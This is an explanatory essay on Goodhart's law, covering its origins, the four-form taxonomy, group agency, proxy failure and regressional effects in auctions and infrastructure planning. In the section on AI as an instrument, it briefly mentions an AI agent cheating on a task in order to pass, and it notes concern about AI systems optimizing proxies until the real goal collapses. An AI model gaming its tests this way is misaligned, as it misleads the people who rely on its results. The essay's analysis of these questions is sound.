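# Goodhart's Law in Institutions: Which of Its Four Forms Need a Goal-Directed Optimizer

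## Goodhart's law and its four forms

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people base decisions on it. If a ministry judges schools by exam results, schools start to teach to the exam, and a good result becomes weaker evidence of learning. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy for the Reserve Bank of Australia. Writers on education, medicine, business and artificial intelligence now use the term too, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

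### Three wordings

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was thinking of the money supply and of a new approach to monetary management that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), the reprint of the paper, describes that approach as "troublesome and at times unhappy" to operate. He did not intend the sentence as a theory. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he called it "a throwaway line in a speech" and said it was better known than hundreds of his more serious articles.

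A statistical regularity can be real, rather than a fluke of the data, and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If those institutions change, for instance because the number becomes an instrument of control, there is no particular reason for the regularity to survive. This point is central to Steele's *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999), but quick retellings tend to omit it.

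Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, studied how governments evaluate their programs. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the harder people will push to falsify it, and the more its use will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first effect can happen without the second. A clerk who secretly alters exam marks makes the marks unreliable without affecting the lessons, whereas a teacher who drops everything except test practice may damage both. Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he initially made the claim only about the United States.

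The version that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. She was following an earlier phrasing by Keith Hoskin, as Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*. Her example was degree grades. The more everyone expects an upper second, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without anyone cheating, even if the students have learned more than their predecessors did.

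The three sentences differ in what breaks and who breaks it. In Goodhart's, a statistical link breaks, and he doesn't specify who or what causes this. Hood and Piotrowska point out that his formulation doesn't contain the word "gaming". Campbell's is about people under pressure, and he adds that the underlying activity is harmed. Strathern mentions neither the statistics nor the people, and she drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes her wording the most memorable and the least careful. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) distinguishes the two older versions similarly, saying that Campbell saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart saw inferences about a system fail when its rules changed. Manheim thinks Campbell had the idea first. Others consider this unsettled, and *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes Goodhart's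 priority as disputed.

The choice between Campbell's wording and Goodhart's matters much more here than who came first, because only Campbell's assumes a population of people with interests to protect.

### Tall people and basketball

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law is a label for at least four different mechanisms. David Manheim then helped him write up the idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which remains the standard classification. Garrabrant's running example, which he repeated in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, is height and basketball, and it is simple enough to illustrate all the terms.

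Suppose a coach wants skilled players but knows only their heights. Skill is the *goal*, which the measure is meant to stand for. Height is the *proxy*, or metric, which the coach measures and uses in place of the goal. Height is useful because taller people are better at basketball on average. To compare the two on one scale, the coach converts each height into the skill that usually goes with it. The *discrepancy* is the difference between the proxy and the goal for a given player. If a player's height converts to a skill of nine out of ten but he plays at a six, the discrepancy is three. The coach is the *regulator*, whoever or whatever sets the proxy and acts on it. In other settings, the regulator might be a ministry, a firm's management or a market. Each player is a *measured party*, the person, firm or option that the proxy scores.

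Manheim and Garrabrant state the same thing more abstractly. For each state s that a system can be in, the goal assigns a number G(s) and the metric assigns another number, M(s). The regulator does not know enough to act on G, so it picks a threshold c and admits only the states where M(s) is at least c. In the coach's case, the rule admits only people who are at least six foot six. Applying the rule doesn't require understanding basketball or wanting anything, so a turnstile that opened only for people of that height could do it.

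### Selection and intervention

The classification depends on the difference between two ways of getting a high score. *Selection* means picking among existing options by their proxy score, without changing them. *Intervention* means acting on the world so that the proxy changes. For example, a coach who recruits tall players is selecting, while one who measures the current team in thick-soled shoes is intervening, and raises the average listed height without changing how the team plays.

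Selection leaves the relationship between height and skill as it was in the population at large, whereas intervention can break it. A coach who selects for height looks at only part of that population. That part may be unusual, and then the selection can go wrong, but the coach has not changed what made tall people good at the game. Giving players taller shoes is an intervention. Height went with skill because long arms and a high reach help near the basket, and shoes add height without adding the kind of reach that mattered. One way to tell the cases apart is to compare people who already have a high score with people whose score somebody has raised. If only the first group does well, the intervention broke the link.

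Most institutions both select among options and give people a reason to alter them. A league that announces a minimum height selects players, but the announcement also gives every short player a reason to change his recorded height. Selection can also happen over many rounds. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as a form of selection pressure, since the survivors of one generation produce the next. Nobody alters any individual option, yet after enough rounds the pool contains options that did not exist at the start. Firms that copy the practices of whichever firm had the best quarter are in a similar position.

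### The four forms

*Regressional.* When the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, choosing by a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the chosen option will on average fall short of what its score suggested. Garrabrant uses the example of basketball, where the best player of the day was only 6'3" and a random seven-foot person in his twenties would probably not be as good. The seven-footer is still a better bet than a stranger of average height, but he is worse than his height alone would suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact metric, though people dispute whether so mild an effect should count as Goodhart's law.

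In the *extremal* form, pushing the proxy far enough leads to cases unlike the ordinary ones where people observed its relation to the goal, and the relation may not hold there. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder; he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The relation can fail because the regulator's model of it was always too simple and the error shows only at the extremes, or because a different process produces the extreme cases, as it did with Wadlow.

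In the *causal* form, the regulator acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link that made the proxy informative. The thick-soled shoes are an example. Garrabrant gives the reverse example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and starts practising basketball. Unlike the extremal form, the causal form does not require the regulator to have been wrong about how things stood beforehand.

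In the *adversarial* form, a measured party with its own goals raises the proxy without advancing the regulator's goal. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Regulators invite this by relying on the proxy, because their reliance makes a high score valuable even to people who don't care about the regulator's goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant remark that the forms often occur together. The regressional, extremal and causal forms describe how a proxy diverges from a goal, while the adversarial form describes who makes it diverge. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge this, noting that the other agents produce their effects through the mechanisms already described. For example, the player who lies about his height is manipulating the metric, which is a causal failure with a different person responsible.

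Later papers have not always kept the labels distinct. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) mathematically models an agent whose reports a principal scores, and calls the agent's change of behavior "causal Goodhart", though Manheim and Garrabrant would probably classify it as adversarial. The overlap is harmless for most purposes, but it confuses the question of which forms need a party with goals. The adversarial form has one by definition, while the question is open for the other three.

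### A goal which the optimizer intends

The regressional and extremal forms ought to be open to a selector that intends nothing, but Manheim and Garrabrant's general definition of a Goodhart effect seems to exclude one. They define the effect as a proxy losing its statistical link to "a goal which the optimizer intends" because of the optimizing. Read literally, this makes an intention part of every Goodhart effect, including the regressional and extremal ones. The coach intends something, so the coach's case fits the definition. The turnstile intends nothing, so if it lets in a crowd of very tall people who cannot play, it is unclear whether that is a Goodhart effect or only the result of a badly chosen turnstile.

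The rest of their paper is in tension with the definition. They say that the regressional and extremal forms need selection pressure but no intervention, and their example, evolutionary selection, has no intentions. One could reconcile the two by saying that somebody must hold the goal, or there would be nothing to fall short of, but that the process that puts pressure on the proxy need not have one. That seems right, but it leaves unclear who holds the goal when the regulator is an organization. Manheim later noticed that both Goodhart and Campbell assume a goal that is understood and coherent. A committee whose members want different things may not have such a goal, and then there may be no metric that correlates with what all of them want.

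Researchers have also modeled Goodhart's law without a goal-directed optimizer. *Proxyeconomics* discusses a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which practices spread by cultural evolution, and which they describe as an instance of Goodhart's or Campbell's law. Because this evolutionary account leaves out agency and purpose, *Proxyeconomics* has to bring them back in from economics.

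The main question is whether each of the four forms requires a *goal-directed* optimizer, one that represents an outcome and adjusts its actions to bring it about, or whether a firm, a bureaucracy or a blind filter is enough. The answer affects what a remedy could look like. If a form depends on somebody's scheming, changing incentives or catching cheats might cure it. But if a filter alone can produce it, an organization staffed entirely by honest people will have it too.

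Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that AI is a special concern because it offers more of that power. *Optimization strength* can be measured by the fraction of options, ranked by the proxy, that a process would accept. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit, so accepting only the top option in a thousand is about 10 bits. A coach who picks the tallest person in a gym of thirty applies about 5 bits, and one who could pick the tallest of eight billion people would apply about 33.

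Much of the recent worry is about AI systems that do the optimizing themselves. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that collapse of the true goal is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, and that optimization must be limited because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Institutions, however, mostly use AI as a tool that searches, ranks and drafts for them. Even if the tool has no aims of its own, it can let a hospital, university or ministry search far more options for the one with the best score. Does that make the extremal form worse, and under what conditions? The coach's case shows why it might, since picking the tallest of thirty people in a gym yields someone who is merely tall, while searching everyone on record yields someone who needed braces to walk.

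## Where the goals sit when an institution optimizes

The claim that Goodhart's law needs a goal-directed optimizer could mean that someone must have a goal that the proxy can diverge from, that the process raising the proxy must aim at something, or that the measured parties must have goals of their own. These three meanings are easy to confuse because the usual examples fit all of them. For example, a ministry wants students to learn, its officials try to raise exam results, and the schools want to keep their funding.

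### Forty clinics and a ranking

Suppose a company runs forty clinics and ranks them each quarter by how many patients each doctor treats. It gives the top ten money to expand and occasionally closes the one at the bottom. The board chose this proxy because it wants healthy patients and believes busy clinics are good ones.

When a company ranks its clinics by patients per doctor and funds the top ones, the ranking can miss the company's goal of healthy patients, whether or not anyone is trying to raise the number. The board could hire a director who notices that shorter appointments would raise it and orders every clinic to shorten them. She has an outcome in mind and chooses her actions to reach it. Or the board could leave the ranking and funding to a spreadsheet. After a few years, the company would do more of whatever its top clinics do, and patients per doctor would rise across the group,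 even though the spreadsheet has no target for the average.

The clinics, too, may or may not have goals that respond to the ranking. A manager who fears closure might split one patient's complaint across two appointments so that the patient counts twice. But if the company keeps the ranking secret, each clinic works as it always has, some with ten-minute appointments and some with twenty-minute ones, and the money goes to the ten-minute clinics. The doctors there have goals, but none that respond to a score they have never heard of. If the longer appointments caught illnesses that the shorter ones miss, the company's doctors could still end up seeing more patients while the patients' health gets worse.

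### Whether the company itself wants anything

So far the goal has belonged to the board, but a board is several people who may disagree. Philosophers and social scientists have long debated whether an organization can have goals at all.

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that group agents such as commercial corporations, governments, political parties, churches and universities exist over and above the individuals who compose them. On their account, an agent is anything that represents how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and acts to close the difference. This is close to the meaning of "goal-directed" here, and an ordinary company with a reporting system, a budget and a board could satisfy it.

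Their case for "over and above" draws on the theory of voting. Suppose three directors agree that they should keep a clinic open only if it is both safe and affordable. Anna thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is safe but not affordable, and Carla thinks it is affordable but not safe. One majority holds that the clinic is safe and another that it is affordable, yet Ben and Carla, who are also a majority, want to close it. A board that takes a majority vote on every question therefore contradicts itself. To be consistent, it needs a further rule, such as voting only on safety and affordability and letting the decision follow. The board then keeps the clinic open against the judgment of two of its three directors, so its position is not simply the sum of the directors' positions.

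The best objection comes from the philosopher Moen. He accepts that people may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do, but he denies that treating groups as agents helps predict or explain their behavior, because it overlooks how members act strategically toward one another. In the same boardroom, Ben knows the voting rule and wants the clinic closed, so he votes that it is unsafe, though he doesn't believe it is. Safety now fails by two votes to one, and the clinic closes. An observer who treated the board as a single agent would conclude that it had come to doubt the clinic's safety, when only Carla doubts it.

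Pauer-Studer (2016) raises a different objection in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*. List and Pettit understand agency functionally, by what a thing does, and she argues that they never show how this connects with the normative side of agency. A functional account might establish that the company steers toward patients per doctor. But people who call the ranking a failure usually mean that the company ought to have been steering toward health, which a functional account would not establish.

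Individualists hold that only an institution's members have goals. "The company wants growth" is then shorthand for what its owners and managers want, plus the rules they work under. An advantage of this view is that it directs attention to people one could question. Its weakness is that an organization's goals seem to bind members who don't share them and to outlast everyone who set them. A nurse who joins a hospital next year will have to serve a purpose she had no part in choosing.

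The view that all goals belong to persons also has difficulty explaining outcomes. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2018) notes that people in competitive systems often report that the pressure stops them from acting on the system's goal, and that the resulting corruption persists although almost everybody acknowledges it. If most of these people dislike where things are heading, their dislike isn't determining the outcome. An individualist can answer that each of them also wants to keep a job, and that these wants, combined by the rules, produce the result. That seems a good answer, but anyone who gives it accepts that a set of rules can drive a proxy in a direction that no member intends. For the question of which forms need a goal-directed optimizer, this matters more than whether groups are agents.

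### An apparent goal is enough for John and colleagues

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), who come from neuroscience, economics and biology, try to bypass the dispute in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They use the name "proxy failure" for what Goodhart, Campbell and others had described separately. Their scheme consists of a regulator, a goal, a proxy and an agent. The first three mean roughly what they have meant so far, except that a regulator is any entity with an "apparent goal", which it pursues by giving feedback to others. An agent is whatever the regulator acts on, and it need not be human, conscious or even active. It is the same as the measured party, which is the safer term because "agent" suggests somebody with plans.

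The apparent goal can be a mere way of speaking. A peahen that chooses a mate by his tail behaves as if she wanted healthy offspring, and biologists can explain a good deal by describing her so, whether or not she represents any such thing. John and colleagues borrow this practice from biology, where it goes by the name of teleonomy. It lets them put very different systems side by side:

| System | Regulator | Goal | Proxy | Measured party |
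|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Rat tails handed in | Residents |
| Health care | Market, funders | Good care | Patient numbers, profit | Doctors, hospitals |
| Economy | Market | Prosperity, wellbeing | Profit, GDP | Companies |
| Social media | The platform's owner | For example, entertainment | Clicks, time on the platform | Videos and other content |
| Mate choice | Peahens | A fit mate | The tail | Peacocks |

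In Hanoi, French officials who feared bubonic plague paid one cent for every rat's tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed tailless rats in the city, perhaps left alive to breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the program, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. Everyone involved had intentions, and John and colleagues think that such cases have misled people about what the phenomenon requires.

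John and colleagues propose two conditions. There must be feedback, so that a high proxy brings a measured party some reward or a better chance of survival, and the system must be complex enough to contain several routes to a high proxy. Some causes raise only the goal, some raise only the proxy, and some raise both. In the clinics, a doctor who sits with a frightened patient may improve health without adding to the count, a needless second appointment adds only to the count, and an extra nurse may improve both. The regulator rewards the proxy hoping to get more nurses. But needless appointments earn the same reward and are often cheaper, so clinics drift toward them, possibly at the expense of time spent with frightened patients. John and colleagues argue that this drift becomes more likely as a system grows more complex, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

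Neither condition requires a plan. John and colleagues argue that even if the measured parties are passive and new variants arise at random, the system will sooner or later arrive at whatever raises the proxy with the fewest resources. One of their examples, which involves no planning, is the opossum, which bears more young than it has teats. In 1920 the zoologist Carl Hartman reported eighteen newborns racing for thirteen teats. Speed to the teat serves as a proxy for a healthy infant, and marsupial young have exceptionally strong forearms. John and colleagues read this as an overinvestment in the test that leaves too little for the rest of the body. They also give an example from the brain, in which addictive drugs raise the dopamine signal that normally marks valuable actions. This example is less clear because the person who takes the drug has intentions, even though the synapses do not.

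The journal printed the article with twenty commentaries, some of which question its basic scheme. The psychologist Bruce Burns points out that people use rules of thumb for years without the rules decaying, although these also replace a hard measure with an easy one. He suggests that proxies fail when the regulator and the measured party want different things, so the cure may be to align their goals better rather than to find a better proxy. If he is right, proxy failure depends mostly on the measured parties' goals. The clinics with the secret ranking are evidence against this as a general rule, because their doctors want healthy patients, as the board does.

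The more damaging objection concerns where the apparent goal comes from. Jonathan Bartlett complains that the article supplies no objective way to identify a system's purpose, which leaves an investigator free to invent one. Tuomas Pernu asks whose desires count, since one system's failure is another's success. Peter Nonacs, an ecologist, shows how easily an apparent failure can disappear when the goal is defined differently. If a peahen's true goal is to have the most grandchildren, a showy mate is an excellent choice, because his showy sons will attract many females. The tail then predicts what she is after, so there is no failure. He argues similarly that a newborn opossum that won the race but died before breeding would gain nothing, so natural selection should settle on the same balance between forearms and health that suits the mother.

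John and colleagues reply that no single goal is the correct one, and that a claim of proxy failure is always relative to a chosen regulator and goal. They ask the reader to imagine peafowl on a neighboring island where large tails never became fashionable. Those birds would waste less energy and be fitter on average, so it is still worth asking whether the tail reflects anything beyond its own popularity. The reply is fair, but although the scheme doesn't require intentions in whatever applies the pressure or in the measured parties, it still requires a goal, which the observer has to supply if the regulator has none.

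### Whose goal counts

Artificial sweeteners show that whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal the observer has in mind. The body uses sweetness as a proxy for nutritional value, and aspartame triggers the sweet receptor about 200 times more strongly than ordinary sugar does. The receptor has failed as a way of finding energy, but a dieter who bought a diet drink to taste sweetness without calories got what they wanted.

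Whether the clinics are doing well depends on whose goals we judge them by. Suppose investors own the company and care only about revenue, which rises with the number of patients. Patients per doctor is then a good proxy for what the owners want, even though the town's health is getting worse. Most people would still say something has gone wrong, but they would be judging by a standard the company never adopted.

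A market has no board to choose its goal, so an observer has little choice but to supply a standard. Economists often use welfare as the standard and treat profit as a proxy for gains in it, reasoning that buyers look for the best value, sellers supply whoever pays most, and resources therefore go where they do the most good. When a factory's profits leave out the cost of its pollution, they overstate its contribution to welfare. Economists call this market failure, and one remedy is to tax the pollution so that the price includes the missing cost.

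Braganza argues that human welfare is not just another purpose invented by the investigator, because society maintains competitive systems artificially and would be unlikely to do so without some rough consensus about what they are for. He concedes that such a goal is hard to define precisely, but argues that one can often say what fails to serve it. For example, research that nobody can reproduce does not further science, whatever the ultimate goal of science is.

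He also shows how to calculate with such a goal. He places every practice on a plane, with one axis for the proxy and another for the goal, and calls the angle between the axes *ga*. The information that the proxy carries about the goal is then

i = cos(ga).

At 0° the two axes coincide and i is 1. At 60° i is 0.5, so an organization that works only for the proxy does half as much for the goal as it would by putting the same effort directly into the goal. At 90° it contributes nothing, and beyond 90° it does harm. Competitors in the model can stray from a goal that no central regulator holds. However, Braganza counts as part of the goal only what individual competitors privately know about it, so the standard comes at least partly from the competitors, each of whom holds a fragment of it, as an individualist would expect.

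In another commentary, José-Miguel Fernández-Dols doubts that a list of proper goals would help. He argues that justice, safety and liberty are too abstract for any measure to capture, and that institutions can last for centuries on the illusion that they are attaining them. He attributes the trouble in Hanoi less to counting rats than to the impossible ambition of rebuilding France in the tropics. John and colleagues accept that such goals are unattainable but think that a proxy can still approximate one. His point is still a useful warning against using welfare as a catch-all, because "welfare fell" is too vague to test, unlike "fewer patients with diabetes got a diagnosis".

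An outside standard seems legitimate if the observer names it before looking at the result and the proxy tracked it to begin with. An observer who looks for a standard afterwards will always find a goal that suffered. John and colleagues, replying to their commentators, distinguish open failure, where a proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to optimization, from closed failure, where optimizing the proxy makes it worse, and only closed failure is a Goodhart effect.

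### The blind-rule test

This suggests testing whether a form needs a goal-directed optimizer by replacing each party that has goals with a rule that has none, then checking whether a gap still opens between the proxy and the goal. The test was devised for this reference and is not an established method, though it draws heavily on the examples that John and colleagues collected.

The test starts with a fixed goal, supplied by the regulator or an outside observer, and a record of how well the proxy tracked that goal beforehand. Both stay in place, because every form needs a goal as a standard. The test then removes aims, first from the process that pushes the proxy and then from the measured parties. If a gap between the proxy and the goal still opens, the form doesn't need the aims that were removed. If the gap closes and reopens only when one party gets its aims back, that party's aims caused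 the gap.

A blind rule responds only to scores that already exist, never to scores it predicts. "Blind" needs a definition because almost any device that reacts to something can look purposeful. This one draws on Bartlett's commentary, which notes that someone with a goal can act now for the sake of a future outcome, whereas natural selection can only favor what already works. Bartlett drew that distinction to keep John and colleagues from conflating two kinds of selection. A blind rule may sort, admit, close, copy or vary things at random, or apply one fixed change to everyone. By this standard a thermostat and the spreadsheet are blind, but the director who ordered shorter appointments because she foresaw the effect is not.

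For the clinics, the test gives two answers within one company. If the spreadsheet allocates the money and the clinics never react, money still goes to the ten-minute appointments, so the loss from short appointments occurs without anyone aiming for it. The needless second visits disappear, because they depended on a manager who feared closure. They could return if some clinic happened to call patients back out of habit and others copied whichever clinic had just expanded, much as bad methods spread in Smaldino and McElreath's evolutionary model of science. Whether that counts as a form of gaming is debatable, and the answer affects how much of the adversarial form remains under the test.

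The test concerns how a process runs, not how it came about, so it still applies even though somebody wrote the spreadsheet for a purpose. The opossums' race had no author at all. A more serious limit is that the test shows only what is sufficient to open a gap. Even if a blind rule can open one, people who aim at the proxy may open it faster or wider, and in a real institution they usually will.

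John and colleagues relate their scheme to Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms. They hold that in the regressional, extremal and causal forms, the measured parties can be passive things that the regulator selects or alters. They treat the adversarial form as a special case of the causal one, different only in that the regulator and the measured party more clearly have distinct goals. If the first claim is right, three of the four forms should still occur when the measured parties have no goals, but this doesn't settle whether the optimization itself needs a goal.

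### AI as an instrument

An institution uses AI as an instrument when the system scores, ranks or generates options for a metric that somebody else has chosen. For example, a company that runs clinics might use a model to score each clinic by estimating its patient numbers for next year, to rank the clinics for the board, or to generate options by drafting ten thousand staff rosters and returning those with the most appointments. In each case the company chooses the metric, and the system has no goal of its own for the clinics.

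Social media platforms have used such instruments for years. Claire Robertson and colleagues, psychologists who also commented on the article, note that ranking by attention tends to promote hostile and divisive posts that users say they don't want to see. They cite press reports, based on whistleblowers, that Meta considered demoting content that was "bad for the world" but decided against it because people then spent less time on its platforms. Managers made that choice, not the ranking system. They compared two metrics and kept the one that served the company, so the proxy was working as far as the company's revenue was concerned.

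An instrument can make predictions, which a blind rule cannot. A system that generates rosters, for example, may well predict which of them will score highly. The test can still handle this case by replacing the system with one that drafts rosters at random and sorts them by the number of appointments. If the best of a million random rosters, which is about 20 bits of optimization, already leaves doctors with no time to examine anyone, then the harm comes from the strength of the optimization, and the system's foresight only made the search more efficient.

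"Instrument" describes a role, so the same software can be an instrument in one case and a measured party in another. An AI agent that cheats on a task in order to pass is a measured party, much like the manager who calls his patients back on Thursday.

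## Regressional: selecting for noise

The regressional form is the easiest one to put through the blind-rule test, because its model has so few parts. Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise.

Suppose a city invites bids to run its buses, and a panel scores each bid. G is the bid's actual value to passengers, M is the panel's score, and the noise is the panel's error, which in this model is the entire difference between M and G. The panel is honest, and its errors are unrelated to a bid's value and average zero over all the bids.

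A panel's scoring errors may cancel out across all bids, but they do not among the winners, because when two bids are equally good, the one the panel overrated ranks higher. The winning bid therefore tends to fall short of its score, though it still tends to be a better choice than the others.

### Ten bids and ten thousand

Suppose the true values and the noise are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18.

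Value and noise have the same distribution and count equally toward the score, so on average each must supply half of it. The winning bid is worth about 1.09. More generally, the expected value of an option with score m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)),

so if the noise had twice the variance of the true values, the winner would be worth only a third of its score.

| Bids | Bits of optimization | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best bid |
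|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

With ten bids the winner's score overstates its value by 1.09, and with ten thousand by 2.72. But the winner's value also rises from 1.09 to 2.72, so the city with ten thousand bids gets much better buses, even though its bus company falls further short of its score. This is why Garrabrant, in his original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls the regressional form by far the most benign of the four and advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway.

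The winner also falls short of the bid that the city would have picked had it known the true values. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish these two shortfalls for firms that test several versions of a product and launch whichever did best. In the ten-bid case, the winner is worth 1.09 less than its score and 0.45 less than the best bid. Only the second shortfall, which they call regret, leaves the passengers worse off. The first is an overestimate, which can still do damage if the city has budgeted on it. In their simulations, picking the version with the highest uncorrected score was the best way to limit regret whenever the versions really differed, and more elaborate corrections were useful mainly for estimating how good the winner was.

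### The same gap without a panel

A machine could replace the panel by adding a random number to each bid's true value, with a gate that admits any bid whose total exceeds 1.81. About one bid in ten would get through. The admitted bids would average 2.48 in total and 1.24 in true value, exactly as if a panel had scored them and the city had kept the top tenth. The machine and gate act only on existing bids, and the bidders know about neither. If the gate instead admitted one bid in ten at random, both averages would be zero. The gap between score and value therefore comes from selecting by score, whether or not anybody wants the score to be high.

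The result doesn't depend on bell curves or a strict cut-off. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, model a decision maker who picks projects by an unbiased forecast but is also swayed by random factors. Without assuming anything about anyone's motives, they prove that forecasts for the chosen projects will be too high on average, and that a stricter threshold increases both the overestimate and the average payoff of the chosen projects.

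The regressional form therefore needs no optimizer with goals, only the standard of comparison that the test always leaves in place.

### Oil leases, investment plans and railways

In some institutions the filter works without anyone comparing the scores. Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse* traces the idea of the curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers who claimed in 1971 that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases "year after year". The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every company, but each company's geologists make their own estimate. The highest bid wins, so the tract tends to go to whichever company overestimated it most, even if the estimates are unbiased on average. The overestimate causes a real loss because the winner has to pay what it bid. More rivals make the problem worse, and Thaler (1988) quotes the engineers as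 saying that a company should feel "ill" after winning against fifty others.

A bidder who thinks ahead can avoid this by asking what winning would reveal about the estimate and bidding less. Economists could prove that rational bidders would do so, which is why, according to a book excerpt in Fortune (2025), the engineers' claim was heresy to them. *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects* reports that inexperienced bidders in laboratory auctions lose money on average and learn to avoid the worst losses only with practice. In these auctions, having a goal and some foresight removes the gap.

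An organization can do the same thing to itself without rivals. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if analysts estimate the value of several projects and management takes the highest estimate at face value, the chosen project will on average return less than estimated. In their simplest case, three projects are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty projects, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

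The curse weakens when the projects really differ, because luck then has less influence on which one gets the highest estimate. If the three true values lie one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and management picks the right project 73% of the time. At two units apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these disappointments in a correction to their article, after a reader found an error in the simulation that had produced their original figures of 0.22 and 0.05. Researchers still often overlook the curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's article, and found that 53 evaluated their policies with a method prone to this kind of optimism.

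Transport planners have debated whether the same gap reflects dishonesty. Bent Flyvbjerg, whose studies of cost overruns are among the most cited in the field, reasoned that honest mistakes would average out to zero. Since costs exceed estimates on average, he concluded that project promoters must be misrepresenting the costs. In this report's terms, he inferred from the gap alone that the measured party had goals of its own.

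Eliasson and Fosgerau wrote their paper to show that this inference is invalid. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021, treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added unbiased random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then seemed to give the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the estimates for the selected projects were too optimistic by about 15% on average, for both costs and benefits. At 50%, the figure was about 30%. In a further simulation, with errors of 40% and only the top tenth of a larger pool selected, costs were almost 40% higher than estimated. The selected projects were still far better than projects picked at random.

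Average overruns in 21 empirical studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size. But Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the size of the errors, since nobody has outcomes for projects that were never built. They accept that some promoters lie and refute only the argument that an average overrun proves it.

Selection seems to explain only part of cost overruns. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed the projects in Sweden's plans from 2010 to 2022. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average as projects moved from early to late planning, after allowing for construction prices, but by only 7% between the go-ahead and the final bill. Most projects changed little, while a minority became vastly more expensive. The bell-curve model predicts a more even pattern, with a modest overrun in the typical project. Eliasson mainly blames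 lock-in, because planners almost never drop a project once it is in the plan, however much its cost grows.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that regressional Goodhart should not count as Goodhart's Law. Height was an imperfect guide to basketball skill before anyone recruited by it, and it is no worse a guide among very tall people. Strathern's wording requires a measure to stop being a good one, and Goodhart's requires a regularity to collapse, but neither seems to have happened here. If the law covered every failure to optimize perfectly with an imperfect measure, it would be obvious even to people who had never heard of it. The reply recommends keeping the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies.

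The same post mentions in passing that the correlation between two variables usually does fall when only part of their range is included. In the bids example, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 over all bids, but 0.38 among the top tenth by score, 0.30 among the top hundredth, and 0.22 among the top ten-thousandth.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how this continues. Let α be the fraction of options that the regulator keeps, and let ε² be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the goal. If both are normal, then as α shrinks, the correlation among the options kept approaches

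ρ(α) ≈ 1 / ( ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π) ).

This goes to zero, so in the limit the score is no help in telling which of the top options is better. But the decline is extremely slow, because α enters only through the square root of a logarithm. For the bids, where ε is 1, keeping one in a million gives about 0.21 by the formula and 0.19 by exact calculation. A more accurate proxy stays useful under stronger selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that there is little to worry about while α stays above exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is about four in a million for an ε of 0.2. For an ε of 1 it is about 61%, so a panel as noisy as the city's loses much of its ability to rank the leading bids under even mild selection. All of this assumes normal noise. A heavy-tailed discrepancy, whose very large values are far more common than under a bell curve, can behave much worse.

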